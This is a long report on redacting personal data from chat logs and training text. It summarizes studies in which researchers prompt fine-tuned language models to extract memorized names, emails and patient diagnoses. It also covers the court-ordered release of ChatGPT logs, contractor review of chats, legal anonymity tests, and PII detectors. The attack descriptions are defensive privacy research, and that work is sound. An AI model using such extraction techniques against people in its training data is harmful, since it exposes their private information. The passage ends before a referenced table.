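Fine-tuning on questions and answers usually trains a model to predict only the answers. Furukawa and Oprea therefore made sure that the assistant's answers contained the personal details. A company might hope that personal details that appear only in users' messages are safe.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks whose answers need no names. The tasks were writing follow-up plans from 26,306 real German hospital discharge summaries, sorting synthetic financial documents into types, and filling in fields from pathology reports. To attack the model, they gave it the 50 tokens before a name in the training text and checked whether it continued with that name.

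Fine-tuning on the discharge summaries clearly raised the probability that Llama 3.2 1B (about one billion parameters) assigned to these names, but the model rarely wrote them out. With the 50 tokens alone, the attack recovered one name both before and after fine-tuning. When the attacker also supplied the first letter, the number of correct completions rose from 25 to 91, but they covered only 15 different names in both cases. Over five training runs, the average was 46 correct completions covering 14 names.

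The higher probabilities are good evidence that the model had learned from the input text. The counts are weaker evidence, because the model could already guess many names without fine-tuning. On the financial documents, for example, correct completions rose only from 3,402 to 3,601. Among larger models, fine-tuning raised the number of names extracted from some with up to four billion parameters, but it had no consistent effect on those with eight to 12 billion.

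DP also had uneven results. On the discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues counted the different names the model produced from anywhere in the dataset. DP cut the average from 1,081 to 273, while the score for the follow-up plans fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. On the financial documents, DP with $\varepsilon = 6$ reduced accuracy from 87% to 75% and left the number of correct completions almost unchanged, at 3,563. On the 2,553 pathology reports, DP reduced the task score from 0.86 to 0.55, although the basic attack had extracted no names even without DP.

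Szep and colleagues did not compare these models with ones trained on redacted input. Redaction should do less harm here than in the medical and legal chats, since a program that sorts documents doesn't have to write names. But the team did mask the PII in the follow-up plans that the model learned to write, and after fine-tuning its output contained 4,507 placeholders, up from 1,788. The redacted models that Furukawa and Oprea tested also learned to write placeholders.

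### How one person's data exposes another's

The estimate of 1.6% to 5.3% treats each missed identifier as leaking independently of the rest of the data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that this assumption can be wrong.

They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. After each tenth of the fine-tuning, they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched the output for addresses from the training set. They had first checked that the original model did not produce these addresses.

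The model did not reproduce some email addresses just after training on them, but did so later, after training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses. Later text that contained similar names usually triggered it. For example, a model that has seen dana.whitlow@example.com once and does not repeat it could start to do so after training on messages from other people called Dana.

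To test this explanation, they found 177 addresses that the model had begun to output late in training, removed the later training text that contained matching names, and repeated that part of the training. The model then output only ten of the 177. This suggests that redacting names from new data may also protect people in older data, although a real tagger would remove less than this filter did. Realistic surrogates might not have the same benefit, because they put new names into the text.

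Borkar and colleagues also tested what happens when a dataset grows. They trained ten models on 10% to 100% of the addresses, in steps of 10%. Every model's training set included the first 10%, but the model trained on all the addresses revealed over seven times as many addresses from that 10% as the model trained on it alone. The total number of addresses revealed also rose, from 57 with half of the data to 283 with all of it.

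Finally, they removed every address that an attack had extracted and trained the model again from the same starting point. The new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. They repeated this until the attack found nothing, which took four rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs did not explain the result, because models retrained without any removals revealed fewer new addresses. The original model had already given the newly exposed addresses a fairly high probability.

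A filter that removes most addresses from an organisation's training data probably lowers the total leakage, since models trained on fewer addresses revealed fewer. But an address that the filter missed may come out of the model trained on the redacted data even if it never came out of the original model. Testing the original model therefore can't show which of the people whose addresses remain in the data are safe. The organisation would have to attack the new model, and do so again after each further round of training.

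Luo and colleagues' objection applies to this study too, since some of the addresses that emerged late may be good guesses prompted by similar names rather than memorized text. Borkar and colleagues did not test a redaction tool, nor did they test other kinds of PII, so it is unclear whether phone numbers or street addresses would behave the same way.

### Hospital records

Two studies trained models on real patient records without redacting them. They show what redaction would have to prevent.

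Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct-8B to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which the model's first suggestion was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. But in 10,000 responses, the model repeated 3,192 health identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A detection tool found the identifiers, and the researchers checked each one against the patient's notes. Some of the dates and ages may be chance matches, but most of the names are unlikely to be.

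They also read 200 of the responses that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 30 identifiers that the tool had missed. Of these, 23 were statements of the patient's sex, which HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule does not cover. The others were five dates or ages and two locations.

The 200 responses contained another 98 sensitive details that the tool was not designed to find. They included 32 mentions of who had provided the medical history (such as a daughter), 29 laboratory findings, and 19 references to a history of substance use or abuse.

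Li and colleagues ran the tool on the model's output, not on the training records, so the 30 misses show the kind of detail the tool would have left in those records but do not measure leakage after redaction. The team also tracked how much text a related medical model memorized during training. Memorization rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy did not peak until the seventh. Stopping training when accuracy peaks therefore limits memorization but does not prevent it.

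In the other study, *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could learn about a particular patient. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices in the United States. Every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as HIV, depression or a record of an abortion. The attacker started with varying amounts of information about a patient and asked the model to write a note about them.

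An attacker who knew only public facts, such as age, occupation and marital status, did no better than chance at learning a diagnosis. Adding the patient's name and medications helped only slightly. Leakage increased sharply when the attacker had the details in an ordinary appointment reminder (the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice location). The model then repeated training text in 95.9% of the notes it wrote, often from several of the patient's visits.

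Ronaghi and colleagues used AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, to measure how well the notes revealed a diagnosis. With the appointment details, the score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The scores were 0.29 and 0.32 lower for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so most of the model's advantage over guessing came from the training patients' own records. The scores count only notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which for abortion and HIV were about a third of the notes on average across prompts.

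Not all the repeated text was revealing. With the appointment details, 36% of the repeated tokens were standard phrases, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have. A test that counts only repeated text would overstate the harm.

Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a model on redacted notes, leaving that to future work. Redaction might be quite effective against this attack, because hospitals remove the appointment details under HIPAA's rules. If the training data never included a patient's name or date of birth beside a diagnosis, those details would not lead the model to the patient's record.

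The number of notes makes this harder to achieve. Patients in the training set had 14 notes each on average. If each note names the patient once and a tool finds 97% of names, a recall that Lukas and colleagues cite for clinical text, the chance that at least one note keeps the name is

$$1 - 0.97^{14} \approx 35\%.$$

Doctors also copy text from one note to the next, so a single missed name could sit beside a diagnosis that appears many times in the training data. In the Qwen experiment, 37.5% of the repeated passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

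### Model size, repetition and access

Most of these models are much smaller than the assistants people use at the end of 2026. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest openly available model in these experiments has 14 billion.

Larger models generally leaked more. Lukas and colleagues extracted 9% of the PII from the smallest GPT-2 trained on the judgments and 23% from the 774-million-parameter version. Furukawa and Oprea compared Qwen models with three, seven and 14 billion parameters, giving the attacker a summary of the symptoms and five guesses at an email address. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 0.6 percentage points for the smallest model and raised it by 4.8 and 13.8 points for the two larger ones. Szep and colleagues found mixed results for models of up to 12 billion parameters, possibly because the names appeared only in the input, or because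 the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

In the one test on a commercial model, Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical chats through its public interface. For an attacker with only a name and 50 guesses, the success rate rose from 5.5% to 13.2% for email addresses and from 2.9% to 8.1% for cities. These gains are close to those for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the interface showed the attacker only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The leakage is therefore not limited to small or old models. Google has since released newer models, and nobody has published the same comparison for them.

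Using invented people makes it easier to prove that a model learned something in fine-tuning, but they differ from real customers. Many of the invented email addresses contain random letters and digits, which makes them harder to guess than a real address made from a name. Each invented person also appears in only a few conversations, while a loyal customer may have hundreds.

The studies differ on how much that repetition matters. Lukas and colleagues found that leakage rose in proportion to how often the PII appeared. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent pattern among details that appeared fewer than ten times. In one of the models that Szep and colleagues trained on discharge summaries, the frequency of a name explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the attack extracted it. The results may differ because Lukas and colleagues counted any PII that the model produced,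 whereas the chat attack had to link a detail to the right person. Repeating a city many times makes the model more likely to write it, but not necessarily to connect it with a particular resident.

Some of the attacks also require access that an ordinary user may not have. The attacks by Lukas and colleagues and by Furukawa and Oprea rely on the probabilities of possible next tokens, which many chat products do not show. Borkar and colleagues and Ronaghi and colleagues needed only the text that the model wrote. However, Ronaghi and colleagues attacked a model that had not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. That training might suppress the repetition of notes, or it might make the model more willing to answer questions about a patient.

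## Redacted chat logs in court and in human review

Since late 2025, lawyers suing OpenAI and contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies have gained access to redacted ChatGPT conversations. Court filings and leaked documents show how people decide that redacted text is safe enough to pass on, but they can't show how often sharing it harms someone. Such harm would be hard to count, because a lawyer or contractor who recognised a user would have little reason to report it, and the user would probably never find out.

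### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They want its chat logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI would have to decompress each log to search it, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the 20 million are randomly chosen consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and exclude business and education accounts.

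In October 2025, the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered instead to search it for passages from their articles and hand over the matching conversations. It would describe the rest with classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories without showing anyone the text. The publishers' expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant to their claims. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) treats the offer as a change of position, because OpenAI had earlier proposed the sample and said it would remove personal information from it. OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to hand over the whole sample.

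On November 7, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. MLex's *OpenAI ordered to produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT logs to US news outlets* (2025) quotes her order as saying that OpenAI had "failed to explain how its consumers' privacy rights are not adequately protected". She pointed to two protections, OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs and a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. She also cited a case in which Anthropic had to produce five million prompts and answers. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered those voluntarily, so the judge there never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for everything.

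### Private content without a name

OpenAI calls its redaction process "de-identification". Its court papers describe the process as removing names, contact information and numeric identifiers, and its public statement adds passwords. In a letter to Wang on November 14, OpenAI (2025) objected to the publishers' use of the word "anonymization" and wrote that the process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as source code, trading strategies, medical details or financial information. Two employees or other witnesses had already said so under oath.

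Dana Whitlow's message would therefore reach the publishers' lawyers much as Presidio left it, with the nurse, the paper mill and the medical leave still in it. If the 35% of conversations with personal data that *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports also held for this sample, about seven million conversations would contain some. A good filter would also miss some direct identifiers. Suppose that one conversation in ten contains a single name or phone number and the filter finds 99% of them. The number left in the sample is

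$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 20{,}000.$$

OpenAI's objection combines the harm of identifying who wrote a conversation with the harm of exposing content that is sensitive no matter who wrote it. For example, a competitor could benefit from reading a company's unreleased source code without knowing which engineer pasted it into ChatGPT. Even perfect redaction of identifiers can't prevent this second harm, which requires limiting who reads the text.

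On December 3, Wang refused to reconsider. She called users' privacy interests sincere but relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. At a hearing the next day, she told OpenAI to give the same logs to a second group of plaintiffs, who are suing as a class.

OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its December 10 brief, OpenAI (2025) said the order would force one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a US district court had ever required. It cited the search histories that AOL released in 2006, from which two New York Times reporters identified a user. It also noted that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own employees' chat logs, which the newspaper had called private. OpenAI argued that she had never explained why the same kind of information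 deserved less protection when it came from people outside the lawsuit.

The brief's main precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals ruling about thousands of wiretapped phone calls. The court said that a protective order was not enough in that case because it could not stop the first disclosure to the other side.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance "in light of the privacy protections already in place", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He distinguished the wiretap case because those recordings were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily. He found no legal authority requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method. Conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles were still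 relevant, since OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT for other things.

The ruling is weak evidence that the redaction works. A district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and neither judge had test results showing how many identifiers the tool missed. They had to decide whether the safeguards together were proportionate to the needs of the case.

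Outside lawyers and commentators disagreed about those safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that attorneys saw almost no threat of re-identification, because only the Times's lawyers and expert analysts would see the data. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls both protections "nonsense" and argues that people can link much of any large anonymized dataset back to individuals.

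The re-identification studies support Techdirt's view that the redacted text can still identify people, and the attorneys' view that its likely readers are unlikely to try. An agent with web search could probably name some of these users, but lawyers who ran one over the logs would risk punishment by the court. Most of the protection that Wang credited to "exhaustive" redaction therefore comes from the protective order. The order protects less against theft of the data, or against a consultant who happens to recognise a friend.

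### Too much redaction

Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). OpenAI had warned in its November letter that it would strengthen its redaction process if it had to hand over the entire sample, which may explain why it removed so much.

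Heavy redaction is a particular problem for this lawsuit because the publishers are looking for passages that ChatGPT copied from news articles, which are full of names, places and dates. If a filter replaces every tenth word, no run of more than nine words survives, and software that searches for longer matches will find nothing. Masks in ChatGPT's answers can protect users but also hide evidence of copying. Wang had cited de-identification as a reason to order disclosure, and she was now asking for less of it so that the disclosure would be useful.

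Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs* reports that, according to OpenAI, the publishers can search the logs but can't copy or print anything not directly relevant to the case. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

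In July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of November 2, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

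### Project Lily

On September 14, 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The report is based on leaked internal documents and real prompts that Cox saw. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, partly to make it flatter users less and stop it from talking as if it were human. They may read whole conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information.

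OpenAI uses its Privacy Filter model to remove personal information before contractors read the chats, and the contractors don't see usernames. But the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's page for the model warns that it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that OpenAI said this happens especially in shorter sessions. This fits how these models use context, since a one-line question may lack the greeting, signature and other mentions that help identify a name in a long email.

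Reviewers could also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. ChatGPT builds these from earlier conversations, and Constantin writes that the summary sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for and where in the world they might live. Tech Times UK also lists hobbies and background details. Even if the filter covers the summary, most of these details have no fixed format and don't identify anyone on their own.

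The summary makes redaction less effective because it puts details from many conversations next to one message. Suppose Whitlow had never mentioned the paper mill. In a state of six million people, about 750 women match the nurse's sex, age and job. If the summary gives the state and a hobby that one person in 100 has, and the hobby is unrelated to the other traits, seven or eight women remain. A filter that checks one message at a time can't account for how much the summary narrows the group.

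OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats. After the article appeared, the company pointed to a help page. An earlier version of that page said OpenAI might send "select portions of content" to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes", under confidentiality and security obligations. The wording covers work like Project Lily, but few users would understand from "data annotation" that a contractor could read their whole conversation. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine this happening.

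Review of this kind is common among AI companies. Constantin reports that Anthropic also has people review chats from users who turn on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

OpenAI told Stein that removing names and contact details does not stop a conversation from being private, and it objected to letting lawyers under a protective order read the redacted conversations. That position is hard to reconcile with Project Lily, in which OpenAI uses a similar step to prepare conversations for hundreds of contractors. The two cases do differ, because OpenAI chose the contractors and can set their terms, while the publishers are its opponents.

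For some purposes, chat logs can be studied without researchers reading them. OpenAI told the court that it de-identified a million messages for a study of how people use ChatGPT and let no researcher read them. Rating the tone of a reply is harder to do that way, but it doesn't obviously require a summary of the user's past.

Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about how private their chats are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They object to outside companies reading conversations without consent, a claim that doesn't depend on anyone having been re-identified.

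### Legal tests for anonymous data

Neither judge in New York had to decide whether the logs were anonymous. Privacy laws do make that distinction, because a company can use anonymous data with few restrictions. The company may still be able to use data that isn't anonymous, but it must meet duties such as telling people what happens to their data. Depending on the law, the test for anonymity concerns the text, the people who might read it, or the promises the company makes.

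| Test | Requirement | Can redaction alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| US health rule (HIPAA), Safe Harbor | Remove 18 kinds of identifier, and have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify the person | Yes, if the tool misses nothing |
| HIPAA, expert determination | An expert finds a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify someone | Sometimes |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used | Rarely, for whole conversations |
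| UK motivated-intruder test | A determined, competent person with ordinary resources can't identify anyone | Rarely, for detailed conversations |
| California's definition of deidentified data | The data can't reasonably be linked to a person or used to infer facts about them, and the company makes binding commitments | No |

HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but its Safe Harbor list is the test best suited to pattern-based redaction. If a hospital held Whitlow's message, Safe Harbor would require removing the name, email address and phone number. The occupation could stay, and so could the age of 41, because the rule restricts only ages over 89. The list covers places smaller than a state, so a strict reader might remove the reference to the town, but a filter looking for place names would miss it.

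The list ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Guidance from the US health department gives the example of a patient whose occupation is recorded as the current president of a state university. A tool has to understand the text to apply the catch-all. The guidance also says that knowing about re-identification studies in general does not count as actual knowledge that a particular record is identifiable. A hospital that knows about research on language models identifying people could therefore still rely on the list.

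Under HIPAA's alternative, expert determination, an expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they can reasonably obtain. The expert could give weight to a contract that forbids re-identification, much as Wang gave weight to the protective order.

The GDPR's test is broader than HIPAA's list of identifiers. Data is personal if the organisation that holds it, or someone else, could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. Whether a text counts as personal data can therefore change as technology improves. Identifying a writer from a vague description once took a skilled investigator hours, and an AI agent can now sometimes do it for a few dollars. HIPAA's list, by contrast, has hardly changed since hospitals had to start complying with it in 2003.

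OpenAI's own records also matter under the GDPR. As long as it keeps an original conversation with the account that wrote it, it can match the redacted copy to that account, while a contractor may be unable to. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this difference in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). An EU banking authority had replaced names with codes in comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, then sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court accepted that coded comments might not be personal data for a recipient who could not identify the people who wrote them. But the authority still had to tell those people about the recipient when it collected their comments, because that duty depends on whether the authority itself could identify them.

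Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily and concludes that OpenAI had to inform users even if a contractor could not identify them. The case concerned a parallel law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data the same way, so the argument is strong. A regulator or court would still have to decide whether the help page told users enough, and better redaction would not settle that question.

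The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses a "motivated intruder" test to answer the "reasonably likely" question. The intruder starts without prior knowledge of the person, but is reasonably competent and can search the internet, consult public records and ask around. The intruder has no specialist skills such as hacking and commits no crimes. The test now includes large language models, which make the intruder far more capable. A company that tests its redacted logs only with a person and a search engine would miss attacks like Li's on the scientists' interviews.

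Whitlow's message might pass this test if no public page connects a nurse of that age with the town. But the test assumes an intruder without prior knowledge, and Whitlow's colleagues have some. An organisation that wants to protect people from those who know them has to consider that case separately.

Editing text alone can't satisfy California's law. A company must take reasonable measures to keep the data from being linked to a person, commit publicly not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract to do the same. The law's definition of deidentified data covers inference as well as linking, so text may fail even without a name if a reader can work out a particular person's health or income from it. OpenAI could meet the contractual conditions for its reviewers and still fail because of what the conversations reveal.

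### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Redacted logs may also become training data, and European regulators assess the resulting model separately. In an opinion adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in its training set and of a user obtaining such data through ordinary queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used.

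The board counts filtering the training data as relevant evidence, but regulators also look at how well the model resists attacks. The board's examples include membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training text. Redaction can work well against some of these and badly against others. In Lukas and colleagues' experiment, it stopped all the PII leaks the researchers could detect but did much less against membership inference.

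Since 2025, California law has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

A developer can't satisfy the European opinion with a recall figure for its filter, because the relevant risk depends on the finished model. Given Borkar and colleagues' results, the developer would have to repeat its tests after each retraining, and it also has to document them. If the records don't show that its measures were effective, a regulator can find that it has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a name from the model.

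## Comparisons with other protections

Pattern-based redaction misses some identifiers, leaves quasi-identifiers in place, and does not prevent a model from memorizing what remains. Researchers have tested several protections meant to fix one or more of these problems, often comparing them with Presidio.

### A detector that reads context

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a detector that anyone can download. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active at a time (OpenAI, 2026). The model runs on a laptop, so an organisation can redact text without sending it to anyone.

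OpenAI first trained Privacy Filter to predict text, then gave it a new output layer that labels tokens. Each layer of the model uses up to 128 tokens on either side of a token, whereas a text generator uses only the tokens before it. The model scores 33 possible labels for every token. One label means "not PII", and the other 32 combine eight categories of PII with four positions (beginning, inside, end and single token). A final step chooses the best sequence of labels for the whole text and rules out impossible ones, such as an end without a beginning. Users can adjust this step to redact more or less.

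Privacy Filter's categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The first six cover only details that concern a private person, so the model should not remove a company's public phone number. None covers jobs, health or life events. Privacy Filter should therefore do about as well as Presidio on Dana Whitlow's message, removing the name, email address and phone number but leaving the references to the nurse and the paper mill.

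On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, the model found 98.0% of the identifying tokens with a precision of 94.0%. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 review the finds that the benchmark had not labelled, and it classified about 10,000 of them as real PII. Excluding these raised precision to 96.8%. Human reviewers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI did not correct the labels for items the model had missed, because GPT-5.4's decisions matched the reviewers' on only 85% of those.

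OpenAI's stress tests show how much the model depends on nearby words. Each example in the table is a short English text containing an identifier, with or without a clue such as "my home landline number".

| Position of the clue | Recall, all types | Recall, phone numbers | Recall, addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the identifier | 86% | 92% | 41% |
| After the identifier | 71% | 57% | 37% |
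| No clue | 58% | 32% | 21% |

When a chatbot user answers a question with only a phone number, that message gives the model no clue. The model also struggled when a speaker agreed on a code word for an account number and gave the number much later. For unusual formats, recall was 98% when "at" and "dot" replaced the symbols in an email address, a format that Presidio's patterns missed in RAT-Bench, but 63% when extra spaces split up an identifier.

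OpenAI warns that the model may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, and initials, and recommends human review for medical, legal and other sensitive text. OpenAI's announcement states that the company uses a fine-tuned version internally and that the model is not an anonymization tool.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the Privacy Filter model on 32 benchmarks without further training. The model beat Presidio on all the English PII benchmarks, with an F1 score of 0.86 against 0.43 on one synthetic collection and 0.46 against 0.27 on medical questions, where GPT-4o scored 0.70. Privacy Filter found 82% of the identifiers in the medical questions, but only 32% of what it marked was correct, partly because the benchmark counts only details about the person asking the question.

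Names were the weakest type. On general news and encyclopedia text, the F1 score for names was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI's own synthetic tests gave 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian. The model is supposed to leave public figures' names unredacted, so a low score on encyclopedia text is not always a failure, but that doesn't explain why the English score was ten times the Farsi score.

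Training on local data can matter more than the choice of model. Uppala fine-tuned an older multilingual model, which beat Privacy Filter on English synthetic text after about 500 labelled examples and in French, German and Spanish after about 100. OpenAI reports that fine-tuning Privacy Filter on a tenth of one benchmark's training set raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.96.

All these scores depend on labels that researchers dispute. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two benchmarks using one written definition per category. In five categories of the AI4Privacy benchmark, 59% to 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. One was a sentence asking someone to bring their "YV9022888", which the benchmark labelled a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Two language models judged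 a sample of the disagreements and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time.

Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, also trained a detector with 141 million parameters on 77 relabelled datasets. They set every detector's threshold to limit false alarms on 100,000 WildChat conversations. At those thresholds, their detector had the highest recall in nine of 14 comparisons under the original labels and in 11 under their own labels. It treats a card number as personal data even if the number fails its checksum, so one mistyped digit would not stop it from flagging the other fifteen.

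Large language models find many identifiers that Presidio misses. *REDACT* (2026) reports that in a multilingual test, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive identifiers, GPT-4.1 found 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions. The sensitivity ratings are uncertain because, although raters agreed on 90.5% of them, most of that agreement would be expected by chance.

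### Thirteen detectors at once

An organisation can also run several detectors and remove whatever any of them finds. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested 15 detectors, including eight language models, two clinical tools, a German tagger and Presidio. They measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents, and recommend combining 13 of the detectors and leaving out two very slow language models.

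| Collection | Identifying words in names found | Harmless words left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 400 German discharge letters | 99.98% | 86.9% |
| 1,268 European court judgments | 99.6% | 85.0% |
| 5,994 news and other texts in English, Chinese and Arabic | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| 58,636 Enron emails | 99.1% | 62.4% |

In the German letters, one of 2,800 mentions of names remained. However, 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier of some type that the researchers meant to replace, such as a name, place or organisation. In the emails, the ensemble replaced more than a third of the words that identified nobody.

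Maier and colleagues replaced names with consistent surrogates and then tried to identify the people behind them. One attack matched the most frequent surrogates with the most common real names and identified nobody. Another compared the words around a surrogate with the words around each person's mentions in other documents. On the original emails, it ranked the right person first out of 3,697 candidates 72% of the time. After replacement, the rate fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker first trained on labelled examples. On the letters, the trained attack was right for about one of 138 queries (0.71%), no better than chance.

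In an October blog post with the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that pseudonymising clinical text with a large enough ensemble "has become very safe". The results support this for names when the attacker has only documents of the same kind, but they provide much less evidence about whole letters and better-informed attackers.

The researchers had inserted the names into letters that were already de-identified, so the names have fewer natural variants than those in a hospital's files. They also left every date in the text, although dates made up 85% of the labelled identifying words, and they note that a real release would have to shift them. Even before replacement, the linkage attack had a success rate of only 2.7% because more than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so its failure after replacement is weak evidence of protection.

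No attacker in the study could search the web or consult hospital records. Morris and colleagues' model, which could compare notes with patient records, picked the right patient for 9% of masked notes. Attackers with web search have done much better on interviews, including the AgentDoxx transcripts, because they use details of the story that remain after names are removed. Discharge letters give them less to work with, since few patients have a public page listing their diagnoses. But a letter about an unusual accident could match a newspaper report, and adding another name detector would not prevent that match.

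The ensemble also removes medical information. Maier and colleagues ran a program that extracts medications from the letters, and it scored 0.371 on the original text and 0.346 after all 15 detectors had acted together. When a majority of the detectors had to agree before anything was replaced, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero. But requiring agreement exposes more people. On the emails, requiring two detectors to agree cut recall for names from 99.1% to 83.1% and raised the number of names left in the text from 152 to 1,816.

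A lost word that hardly affects such a score may still matter to a doctor. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a computer scientist and a physician reviewed items that three tools had wrongly removed from two sets of notes, reading 500 items per tool from each set. In rheumatology referral letters, 3% to 18% of these removals changed clinical information. In discharge summaries from a large public collection, 50% to 89% did. For every tool, physicians rated more than two thirds of these changes as serious. A union of detectors includes the false positives of every detector in it, so it needs this kind of check before a hospital relies on it.

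### Rewriting tested against web search

Instead of removing spans, a language model can rewrite a text so that its details fit more people. Li, Wen and Li tested this on 53 of the Anthropic interview transcripts. They chose these because an earlier attack had found a likely match for each one. Their own method, AURA, works in stages:

1. A model with web search reads the transcript and lists details that could identify the speaker, in addition to eight standard traits such as age and occupation.
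2. A model rewrites the text repeatedly until another model can no longer infer the listed details, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
3. Software compares the rewritten text with the original and masks every span that changed.
4. A model proposes several sets of replacements for the masked spans only, which keeps the rest of the transcript as the speaker said it.
5. The system selects the version that reveals least, and uses lost information to break ties.

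Three models with web search then tried to name the speakers. A language model also tried to recover 4,758 pairs, each linking a fact about the speaker's background to something the speaker said. The last column of the table shows the share it could still recover, as a measure of how much of the interviews' content a researcher could still use.

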